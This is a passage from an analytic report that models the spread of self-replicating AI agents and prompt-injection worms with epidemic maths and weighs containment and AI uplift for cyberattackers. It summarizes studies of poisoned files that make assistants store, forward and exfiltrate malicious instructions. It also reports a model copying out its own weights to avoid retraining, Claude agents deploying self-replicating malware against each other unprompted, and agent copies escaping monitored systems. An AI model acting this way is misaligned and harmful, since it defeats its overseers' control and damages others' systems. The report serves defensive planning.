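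The paper's own answer for this case is 37%. It uses logarithms to convert both per-cycle numbers into continuous rates, which gives ln(1 + 2) = 1.10 for infection and −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69 for removal. Their ratio is 1.58, and 1 − 1/1.58 is 37%. The disagreement is over whether a clean-up also catches the agents infected since the last one. If 100 infected agents early in an outbreak infect 200 more, a clean-up that reaches only half of the original 100 leaves 250 infected. A clean-up that reaches half of all 300, as the logarithms imply, leaves 150.

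With fewer contacts, this choice determines whether the model predicts an outbreak. At one contact per cycle and a success rate of 63%, 100 infected agents grow to 113 under the first assumption but shrink to about 82 under the second. Even the 75% is somewhat too high, because several infected agents may approach the same target in one cycle, and allowing for that lowers it to about 60%. A planner who uses such a model should write down what happens within a cycle and in what order before trusting the percentage.

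Estimates of spread also depend on what counts as an infection. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands the agents could run, none of the harmful commands worked, but agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Counting only agents that did damage would have given zero infections, even though the worm spread almost as before.

The main trials used OpenClaw's default settings, without those command restrictions and without a sandbox around the agent's tools. When the researchers turned the sandbox on, the worm infected nothing. None of the 82 public configuration files they could read had the sandbox enabled. The test chats also lacked the ordinary traffic and human onlookers that might slow a real worm.

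*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a slower kind of contact. In its simulations, each person has a private assistant that never communicates directly with other assistants and only reads and writes files that users share. A poisoned file contains instructions for the assistant to remember a false preference or a harmful instruction and include it in whatever it writes next. In the main version, the assistant also sends each new file to the attacker's server, which restores the malicious text to its original wording.

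The largest simulations started with three poisoned files and ran 30 assistants for 60 time steps. The researchers ran three of these simulations with each of four models. They traced which assistant had infected which and found chains of up to eight hops.

| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k | Assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | above 1,000 | 60–80% |
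| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 90–100% |

Each early figure is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. A single assistant that infected 19 others raised Kimi's figure from about 1.4 to 2.12. The generation time was around ten steps for every model, mostly because of how often the schedule gave each assistant something to do.

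R fell below 1 because uninfected assistants were running out. Nobody cleaned the assistants' memories, and almost all infected assistants kept the instructions. The early R is therefore a poor input for the SIR formula, which would predict that 44% of Luna's assistants catch the infection. In fact 60–80% did, because infected assistants could keep spreading the instructions as long as any uninfected ones remained.

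Spread was uneven. Across all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of infections. For Kimi and DeepSeek, the dispersion parameter k, which is lower when spread is more uneven, is in or near the range of 0.1 to 0.6 that *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives for SARS and COVID-19. Uneven spread makes an outbreak from a single introduction more likely to die out, but outbreaks that survive can be sudden and large. With the pooled values of 1.66 for R, the average number of assistants each infected assistant infects, and 0.79 for k, an outbreak that starts from one assistant in a large population would die out by chance about 64% of the time. If every assistant had the same expected number of onward infections, that would happen 33% of the time.

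The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, as the hub example suggests. In the 36 smaller simulations, with 3 to 12 assistants, the shape of the network explained almost none of the differences in spread. Those networks linked people at random and had few pronounced hubs, so they were a weak test of how much hubs matter.

Files also acted as a kind of host for the instructions. One infected file passed them directly to 14 assistants over 41 steps, long after its author had finished with it. Resetting an assistant's memory makes it susceptible again, so the same file can reinfect it if the file is still in circulation. A planner who counts only assistants will miss this reservoir of infected files.

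The attack relied on OpenClaw's usual settings, which let assistants save anything to memory without screening and send files to almost any public web address. In a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the attacker's server, one poisoned file fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a third hop in 12% of runs. The spread was limited mainly because assistants left the malicious text out of what they wrote. The researchers had also designed the large simulations so that instructions could reach every assistant. The R values therefore apply to a connected office with weak defenses, and a different office would need its own estimate.

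### The ability to replicate and the tendency to do so

In the Palisade, Toronto, AgentWorm and file-sharing experiments, researchers set out to make something spread. They measured whether a system can copy itself or a text when somebody wants it to. That is enough for planning against criminals, because a criminal supplies the intention. An AI system that spreads on its own initiative also needs a tendency to try, and Air and colleagues stress that they did not measure that tendency.

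The evidence on whether AI agents tend to replicate themselves is mixed and depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues report that success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%.

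Agents can also deploy self-replicating code during ordinary work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three Claude agents, each told to convert the same software to a different programming language. According to *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, the agents did not know about one another. Without being asked to, they ended up deploying self-replicating malware against each other, though Claude did not copy itself.

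For text instructions, tendency means how readily an agent obeys and passes on what it receives. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* also summarizes a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which some instructions survived 20 hops between agents. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions cut transmission to nearly zero, even against more than 150 variants evolved to get past it. Zhang and colleagues found warnings less effective. The strongest they tried reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. They found that agents gave the warning and the worm's text equal authority because both were in the same trusted file.

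A model's tendency to copy itself largely determines how often an outbreak starts. After that, each copy will probably try again, because it has the same weights as its parent and often the same prompt (in Palisade's four-machine chain, each agent passed on the original prompt). Its ability to copy itself therefore determines R.

Even a low tendency to self-replicate can lead to many attempts when many agents are running. If a developer watches 10,000 test sessions and sees no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there could be as many as 300 attempts over a million sessions. With Palisade's 19% success rate, 57 of those 300 would produce a working copy, if the agents found servers as poorly defended as the ones in Palisade's test.

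## Containing spread, and what the disease comparison leaves out

Whether 57 escaped copies die out or multiply depends on R. Defenders can lower R by reducing the number of contacts, the chance that a contact passes on the infection, the time before removal or the share of hosts still susceptible. Halving any of these halves R.

In the AgentWorm example, R was 4. To end that outbreak with one change alone, a defender would have to push one value below the threshold in this table:

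| What the defender reduces | Value when R is 4 | Value when R is 1 | Computing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per cycle | 5 | 1.25 | Network separation, fewer shared folders and chats |
| Chance of transmission | 40% | 10% | Sandboxes, limits on what agents may save |
| Time before removal | 2 cycles | Half a cycle | Monitoring, shared incident reports |
| Susceptible share | 100% | 25% | Patching, varied software |

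Smaller changes to all four values can also reduce R substantially. Cutting each by 30% brings it down to 0.96. But an outbreak with an R just under 1 ends slowly. At 0.96, 100 cases would grow to about 2,500 in total before the outbreak stopped, compared with 200 at an R of 0.5.

### How many hosts to protect

Vaccination reduces the susceptible share. If a share v of hosts is immune, R falls to R × (1 − v), which is below 1 when v is greater than 1 − 1/R. A defender has to protect more than a third of hosts when R is 1.5, more than 75% when R is 4 and more than 90% when R is 10. The share of agents infected at equilibrium in the SIS model was also 1 − 1/R. The two match because an infected agent can't catch the infection again until it recovers, so it blocks new cases just as an immune one does.

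The formula assumes that protection works completely. If it stops only a share e of infections, the required coverage rises to (1 − 1/R)/e. With an R of 4 and 90% effectiveness, that is 83% of hosts. At the same R, if effectiveness is below 75%, protecting every host is not enough. The strongest warning in the AgentWorm study cut the worm's success rate by 43%. If every agent had a warning that effective, an R of 4 would fall only to about 2.3.

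The formula also assumes that protected hosts are scattered at random and that all hosts mix evenly. Suppose 750 of a company's 1,000 agents are protected, and the other 250 work in one office and mostly exchange messages with each other. Coverage is 75%, but R inside that office is still close to 4.

Uneven contacts can also help the defender. In the earlier network of 100 agents, ten of them hubs, R was about 2.1, so under the formula the defender would need to protect 52 agents chosen at random. Protecting only the ten hubs would lower R to about 0.1. A security team that knows which agents and files have the most readers should protect those first.

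### Separation, patching, removal and variety

Separating networks reduces contacts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes isolating the company's riskier research work so that one compromised program can't reach the internet or another internal network by itself. The company also removed shared services that could be vulnerable, which are hubs in epidemic terms.

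How well separation contains an infection depends on how accurately the defender has mapped the network's connections. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, gives an example with four machines, where a defender wants to keep machines 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even steps, 0 connects to 1 and 2 connects to 3. At odd steps, 0 connects to 2 and 1 connects to 3. A defender who inspects the network at an even step finds no connection to block, yet an infection can get from 0 to 3 in two steps.

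In a network of 16,384 machines designed on this principle, the defender would see no crossing links 93% of the time but would have to block 8,192 of them. Ordinary networks change much less. Takashita found that two years of snapshots of the real internet, from 2024 to 2026, contained only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many crossing links as a single snapshot, after allowing for growth.

AI agents may be closer to the designed case, because they can load new tools as they work. In the one coding agent that Takashita inventoried, 30% of the tools were visible at the start of a session. The agent could also still perform five of ten kinds of action through its command line after the named tools for them were removed. A defender should therefore list what an agent can reach, not what it has used so far.

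Patching makes hosts immune to a particular attack, but only if people install the patch. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic proposed to automate updates and restrict the access of any device that fell behind until it was updated. The restriction is useful because it also reduces the contacts of the machines most likely to become infected.

In 2003, David Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to respond to contain an internet worm like Code Red, which had infected hundreds of thousands of machines two years earlier. Even if every network took part, blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if the delay was less than about 20 minutes, while filtering out the worm's code worked with a delay of up to about two hours. Filtering allows more time because a filter stops every copy once it is in place, whereas each newly infected machine's address has to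 be blocked separately. An AI worm that composes its attacks as it goes gives such a filter less to recognize.

OpenAI's current target is of the same order. Its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, which allows about an hour in total. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so in an hour a model with their highest success rate, 81%, would make 0.8 to 1.6 copies on average. One with a 19% success rate would average at most 0.4.

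By this rough measure, an hour is fast enough for the weaker model and borderline for the stronger one. OpenAI's clusters are surely harder to break into than Palisade's test servers, but a copy that reached someone else's server would be outside OpenAI's monitoring. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

In November 2026 OpenAI published further measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research systems can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Those 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act, which would probably be most of the delay in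 a real incident.

Shared reporting shortens that delay for everyone after the first victim. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a process for sharing intelligence about new ways to bypass its models' safeguards. Similar notice about a spreading worm would let a second company look for the infection before it had symptoms.

Varied software limits how many hosts one attack can infect. If a network is split equally among four operating systems and a worm can attack only one of them, an R of 4 falls to 1. Variety helps less against an agent that can find flaws on its own. In Palisade's chain of four machines, each server had a different kind of flaw. Air and colleagues put no attack code in the prompt, but the model found and exploited all three.

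### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle pathogens follow biosafety levels, which run from 1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola. The precautions get stricter at each level. In 2023 Anthropic borrowed the idea for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, and called its version AI Safety Levels.

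GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these levels were sets of precautions Anthropic had to have in place before its models reached the matching level of capability. If it couldn't meet that requirement, it would pause development and deployment. Autonomous replication was one of the capabilities that required the third level, ASL-3.

In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded self-replication to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger safeguards. The company had originally included self-replication so that it had some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that replication at those levels did not require ASL-3. Air and colleagues note that the February 2026 rewrite removed self-replication from the thresholds.

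It is still absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. That version's four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic still uses the name AI Safety Levels for precautions already in use. It found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers that developers make a strong argument for safety.

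The comparison with laboratories was weakest on containment, because nobody can write a standard list of precautions for a model that doesn't exist yet. A standard list of gloves, filters and airlocks makes sense in a laboratory because the biosafety officer usually knows which microbe is there and how it spreads.

OpenAI made a similar change. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, it would not deploy a model whose risk in a tracked category remained above "medium" after safeguards, or develop one further if the risk remained above "high". The tracked categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*. Autonomous replication is a "research category", which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but doesn't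 yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI studies such capabilities, but they do not hold up a release.

AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. On his reading, OpenAI worries about replication only when somebody can name a specific harm that would follow. He thinks defending only against moves one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with autonomous systems.

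OpenAI's choice has some merit, because a model that spreads by breaking into servers needs hacking skill, which OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes containment measures that the company applied under cybersecurity when the model reached the "Critical" level. The company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved versions of it and monitored all its use of tools, even internally.

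A cybersecurity threshold would miss other ways of spreading, such as an agent that rents servers or instructions that are passed on as text. Anthropic's table has no cybersecurity threshold, although its entry on misaligned systems covers some of the same risks. A planner therefore can't conclude from either company's thresholds that a model is unable to copy itself. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

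### A patch is not quite a vaccine

A measles vaccine protects for decades because the parts of the virus that the immune system recognizes change little. But a software patch fixes only one flaw, and a worm that reads new security advisories, like the one Guan and colleagues built, can then exploit another.

Suppose a worm has an R of 4 when no machines are patched, and 80% of machines then get the patch for the flaw it uses. R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Now a vendor announces a new flaw that affects half of all machines, and the worm starts exploiting it before anyone has installed the fix. The susceptible machines are the 20% that never had the old patch plus half of the rest, or 60%. R rises to 2.4. If each generation takes a day, one infected machine leads to about 14 new infections on the third day.

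Pathogens can get around medicine too, as when an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. But bacteria have to wait for a useful mutation, while the worm can use security advisories as soon as defenders can. Withholding the advisories would leave the defenders unprotected. So the share of machines already patched on the day of an outbreak matters less than vaccination coverage does for measles, and the time it takes to install the next patch matters more.

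### Copies that die out while their number grows

Keeping R below 1 may not be enough even if the worm never changes. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) considers a company that lets its coding agents copy themselves to divide large tasks. A small fraction of the copies end up outside the authorized system. Monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorized family eventually dies out. Cadotte proves that the expected number of unauthorized copies can still grow without limit if the authorized population keeps expanding.

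Suppose the company starts with 100 authorized agents and their number doubles every generation. Each generation also produces one unauthorized copy for every 100 authorized agents, and each unauthorized copy leaves half a successor on average. After one generation there is one unauthorized copy. After two there are 2.5, because that copy leaves half a successor and the 200 authorized agents produce two new escapes. The number rises to 5.25 after three generations, 10.6 after four and about 683 after ten.

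The defenses that would help most are not the ones that R suggests:

| Change from the start | Unauthorized copies in generation 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 683 |
| Halve the successors each unauthorized copy leaves | 585 |
| Remove unauthorized copies before they leave any successors | 512 |
| Halve the rate of escape | 341 |
| Keep the authorized population at 100 | 2 |

512 copies remain even if containment after escape is perfect, because the tenth generation adds that many. A team that measured only R would have found 0.5 and thought the problem was solved.

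Epidemiologists know that a country can have measles cases every year with an R below 1 if travelers keep bringing the virus in. Cadotte's result therefore counts more against the rule of thumb "get R below 1" than against the comparison with disease. The result also depends on the authorized population growing indefinitely, which limited computing power would prevent. But a company can easily double its number of agents several times, and most of the damage in this example comes from the last few doublings.

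Takashita's analysis supports the obvious remedy, a cap on authorized copies. If each agent asks to start five others, the population shrinks only when the operator approves fewer than one request in five. Above that rate, refusing individual requests won't contain the growth, so the operator needs a fixed limit on total activations.

Another of Cadotte's examples concerns defenses that work separately but fail when they alternate. In an office, for example, malicious instructions might spread through emails and shared files. Under the first rule, agents can't read shared files, but an agent that reads an infected email writes two infected files. Under the second, agents can't read emails, but an agent that reads an infected file sends two infected emails. Either rule ends the outbreak within two generations if it stays in force. But if the office switches rules every generation, starting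 with the first rule and an infected email, the number of infected items doubles each time, a problem that testing each rule separately would not reveal.

### David Manheim's objection

The researcher David Manheim argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are much more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine understands increasingly well. AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy, courts or politics, few of which have proved robust.

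He also points out that countries have banned biological weapons, spend enormous sums on public health and require doctors to report certain diseases to known authorities. Laboratories have safety protocols that mostly work when people follow them. For AI, he found no agreement on what to report, no body to receive the reports and few people working on the risks.

Some of this is out of date. GovAI's analysis lists laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on the companies' own safety frameworks. The lack of institutions was also a weak reason to reject the comparison, since it could equally be a reason to copy what public health has built. The point about targets is stronger. The coverage formula needs a list of hosts to determine when 75% of them have protection. Such a list exists for a particular worm on a particular network, but not for "AI risk" as a whole, so the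 formula can't be used to set a coverage target for society.

One commenter replied that people can't communicate, or even think, without analogies. Even telling people that AI runs on computer chips makes them think of other things that run on chips, and some of those associations will mislead them. The commenter defended a modest use of the comparison, which is to point out that hobbyists may freely invent programming languages but not viruses, and then explain why AI belongs with viruses.

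Manheim accepted that analogies are necessary, and he did not object to saying that AI is advancing exponentially and that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early. But he opposed the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens, because it leaves out the specifics. Another commenter suggested that computer security was the better comparison for some biological questions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Manheim agreed for cases when the danger is stolen information, but he had heard that security specialists often dislike comparing computer viruses with biological ones.

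The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both would accept a comparison that makes one claim and gives the reason for it. The calculations of R are comparisons of this kind. The claim is that something copies itself at a measurable rate, and researchers can check this in the logs.

### Signs that the model no longer fits

The clearest warning sign is that the spread changes route after each countermeasure. Suppose R is 1.6, with half the infections passing through shared files and half through chat. Closing the shared files should lower R to 0.8. If R soon returns to 1.5, with more infections through chat or through a channel nobody had listed, the routes are not independent and the forecast of 0.8 was wrong.

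A switch to a new channel after a block doesn't by itself prove that anything is planning. When a company closes a shared folder, its staff may send the same files by chat. Selection can also produce the change, as variants that happen to use chat replace the others, but this usually takes several generations and leaves failed variants in the logs. If many copies switch at once, or switch before the block takes effect, that points to an attacker or an AI system that is tracking the defense. The team then needs to model an opponent that adapts.

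Some agents already have more than one way to spread. Most of Palisade's successful copies came directly from the attacking machine, but in a few runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, without any suggestion to do so. Blocking large transfers between machines would not have stopped those copies, and an investigator tracing the outbreak through such transfers would have missed them.

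The pattern of victims is another clue to whether something is selecting targets. An infection that spreads by contact mostly reaches well-connected hosts first, as it did in the file-sharing simulations. If it first reaches a backup server or an administrator's account with few connections, something is probably selecting targets. New cases that can't be traced to any earlier case suggest a continuing source, as in Cadotte's example. The team should look for that source among the authorized agents before it puts more work into removal.

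Finally, the number of cases may have little to do with the amount of harm. An agent that reaches the payroll database without copying itself has an R of zero, but it can do more damage than a thousand agents that copy themselves between idle machines.

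## Estimating what AI adds to a human attacker

If a person sent the agent that reached the payroll database, a planner will want to know whether that person could have got in without the agent. Under the weapon model, the planner estimates how many people want to cause a particular kind of harm, what share of them already can, and what share could with help from AI.

### The formula for misuse risk

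For one type of attack by one type of attacker:

expected damage per year = W × c × D

W is the number of people who would carry out the attack in a given year if they had the means, c is the share of them who have the means, and D is the average damage per attack. If AI raises the capable share from c₀ to c₁, the damage it adds is W × (c₁ − c₀) × D.

Most attacks take several steps, so c is the share of people who can do the first step, times the share of those who can also do the second, and so on.

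Suppose 50,000 professional hackers work alone, and one in 25,000 would release a destructive worm in a given year, so W is 2. One in 1,000 can write the exploit, the attack code that lets the worm into other machines. Of those who have an exploit, one in ten can build the rest of the worm. If a worm does $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $50 billion, or $10 million a year.

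If AI enabled a quarter of these hackers to write the exploit, the expected damage would rise to $2.5 billion. If AI instead helped only with the rest of the worm, so that everyone with an exploit could finish it, the expected damage would rise to just $100 million.

Exploit writing is the bottleneck in this example, the step that stops most people now. AI help matters most there because the share of hackers who can write exploits could rise a thousandfold, while the share who can build the rest of the worm could rise only tenfold. Once a quarter of the hackers can write exploits, that share can grow only fourfold, and the bottleneck moves to building the rest of the worm.

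The result is sensitive to every input:

| Change to the case with AI | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion |
| Four willing hackers a year, not two | $5 billion |
| AI enables 5% to write the exploit, not 25% | $0.5 billion |
| AI also enables half of those with an exploit to build the rest | $12.5 billion |
| Each worm does $10 billion of damage | $0.5 billion |
| Each worm does $150 billion of damage | $7.5 billion |

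These inputs are round numbers, but most are close to estimates in the GovAI study of computer worms, the most detailed public attempt at this kind of calculation for cyberattacks.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and the hardest step

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack code that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the tools, EternalBlue, could take over Windows machines without any action by the user. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm on May 12, and Russia used it in NotPetya on June 27. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti used.

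Halstead and Righetti's best evidence that exploits are the bottleneck is the timing of major worms. Nobody launched one for years, and then two appeared within three months of the EternalBlue leak. Exploits also take more time and money to obtain than the code that does the damage. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and brokers pay $1–7 million for exploits of this class, whereas code that encrypts or wipes a victim's files now sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti also looked at exploits that investigators had caught in real attacks since 2020, and attributed none of the elite ones to hobbyists or lone professionals.

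They acknowledge a problem with this argument. Anyone could download EternalBlue for free, and plenty of lone hackers would presumably have liked to use it, yet only states built damaging worms with it. The other steps must therefore be hard too, at least in the few months before most people had installed Microsoft's patch. Even North Korea's programmers made mistakes when they built WannaCry, which checked for a certain web address and stopped encrypting files if it found a page there. About seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address and halted most of the damage.

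So an AI model that could write exploits but not build worms would add much less risk than one that could do both. Halstead and Righetti expect models to gain the two abilities together, because both depend on general coding skill. That seems right for current models, so the $12.5 billion row of the table is at least as relevant as the first.

Damage is hard to estimate, even for attacks that have already happened. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines and caused $1–4 billion in damage, and that NotPetya infected about 670,000 and caused roughly $10 billion. The NotPetya damage figure relies mainly on one academic study, which found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on the affected companies. A second method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's estimate, gives only $2.6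 billion.

A worm could do more damage than WannaCry did. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a severe one today would do $10–150 billion of damage. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours, and 12 more hours at that rate would have meant some 248 million infected machines and $2.2 trillion of damage. They reject that figure because spread slows as vulnerable machines run out and defenders react, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

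### What the survey found

For the other inputs, Halstead and Righetti combined their own judgment with a survey they ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts took part. In the second wave, that winter, 13 superforecasters and only four experts responded. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

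The survey divided attackers into five classes. "Willing" in this table means the chance that at least one member of the class would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to.

| Class | Estimated number | Can write an elite exploit (Halstead and Righetti) | Willing (Halstead and Righetti) | Willing (median expert) | Willing (median superforecaster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | about 1 million | 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
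| Lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 100–1,000 | 6% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 33% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | about 5 | 95% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, few people are both willing and able to carry out an attack. AI that helped lone professionals do so would remove that protection.

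The study multiplies each class's willingness by its capability to get its chance of attacking, p. The chance that at least one class attacks is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅). If we put each group's median answers into this formula, including their answers about the other steps in building a worm, the yearly chance of an attack without further progress in AI is about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Combining medians this way is rough, but it shows how far apart the groups' estimates are. Two attacks in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 would suggest a yearly chance of about 12%.

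The groups also disagree about who would attack. The experts attribute most of their 38% to the most capable states, while the superforecasters worry more about criminal groups and countries like North Korea. The difference matters for policy because safeguards on a chatbot may stop a lone professional but will do little to stop China or Russia.

If AI enables a quarter of lone professionals to write elite exploits, the model gives the roughly $1–10 billion a year in added damage mentioned earlier. This figure covers only the first major worm and excludes any benefit defenders get from the same AI. The 90% confidence interval for each group's expected damage spans one to two orders of magnitude.

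The researchers also asked forecasters to estimate the overall risk directly. The AI scenario raised the median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's from 5% to 15%. Expected damage from all such worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible, since past worms have cost on the order of $1 billion a year. The relative increase, between two- and fivefold, is probably more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

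The model's answer could be too low because the formula assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable. It turns "25% of lone professionals can write an elite exploit" into a 25% chance that the whole class can. But an attack needs only one person who is both willing and able. The superforecasters' 99% estimate for willingness implies an average of 4.6 willing people a year, if people decide independently. The chance that at least one of them is in the capable quarter is 68%. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate input for the number of actors might have been better.

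The forecasts of when AI would reach this level now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives two years for each group). In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

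None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed had all the features of an elite exploit, and nobody seems to have run the scenario's test on moderately skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and say an open-weight model at Mythos's level might pass that test. A planner should treat the AI scenario as describing the present or the very near future.

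### Trials with novices in biology

A randomized trial measures uplift more directly than a survey does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and half had only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

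Four people in the LLM group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed the core of the workflow, which was not a significant difference. With so few completions, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate with LLMs) to 2.62.

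Novices gained much more on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Average scores rose from 0.05 to 0.28 on a virology test and from 0.17 to 0.78 on one coding exercise.

The two results are consistent if practical skill is the bottleneck. Better answers help a novice plan an experiment, but the novice still has to keep cells alive and samples clean. Using the larger figure as the uplift for the whole process assumes that people fail mainly because they lack knowledge, but the laboratory trial suggests that most of them failed for another reason.

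The laboratory result, published in February 2026, is also dated because it tested models from mid-2025. Newer models may be better at guiding someone through practical work. Even an up-to-date trial would provide only c₀ and c₁, and only for the steps it tested. It wouldn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses the problem of converting test results into estimates of risk.

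### A network with no planted way in

Some tests leave out the human attacker. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Such networks usually contain deliberate weaknesses, but security reviewers checked this one's design and nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

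GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Progress has been quick. On an earlier, easier network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

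Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this one network. Twelve attempts on 12 different companies' networks would give better evidence about companies in general.

The test had no comparison group of people working without AI, so it didn't strictly measure uplift. This makes little difference, because if a model does all the work by itself, the attacker's skill no longer matters, and c₁ becomes the share of willing people who can get access to the model with its safeguards off.

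Conditions in the test favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But real attackers can also pick weak targets and try many of them, an advantage the test left out. If a run costs $200 on average and real defenders stop 95% of attempts, an attacker who tried 20 companies would expect to get into one, for $4,000. That is within the $10,000 that the GovAI study assumes a lone professional can spend on an operation.

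Breaking into one company is also a different task from writing code that works on ten million machines. FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, is a more relevant test for the second task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, which Irregular calls "Elite", though it defines that term differently from GovAI. These results support a high estimate of c₁ for targeted break-ins and a more cautious one for global worms.

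### Refusals, vetted access and head starts

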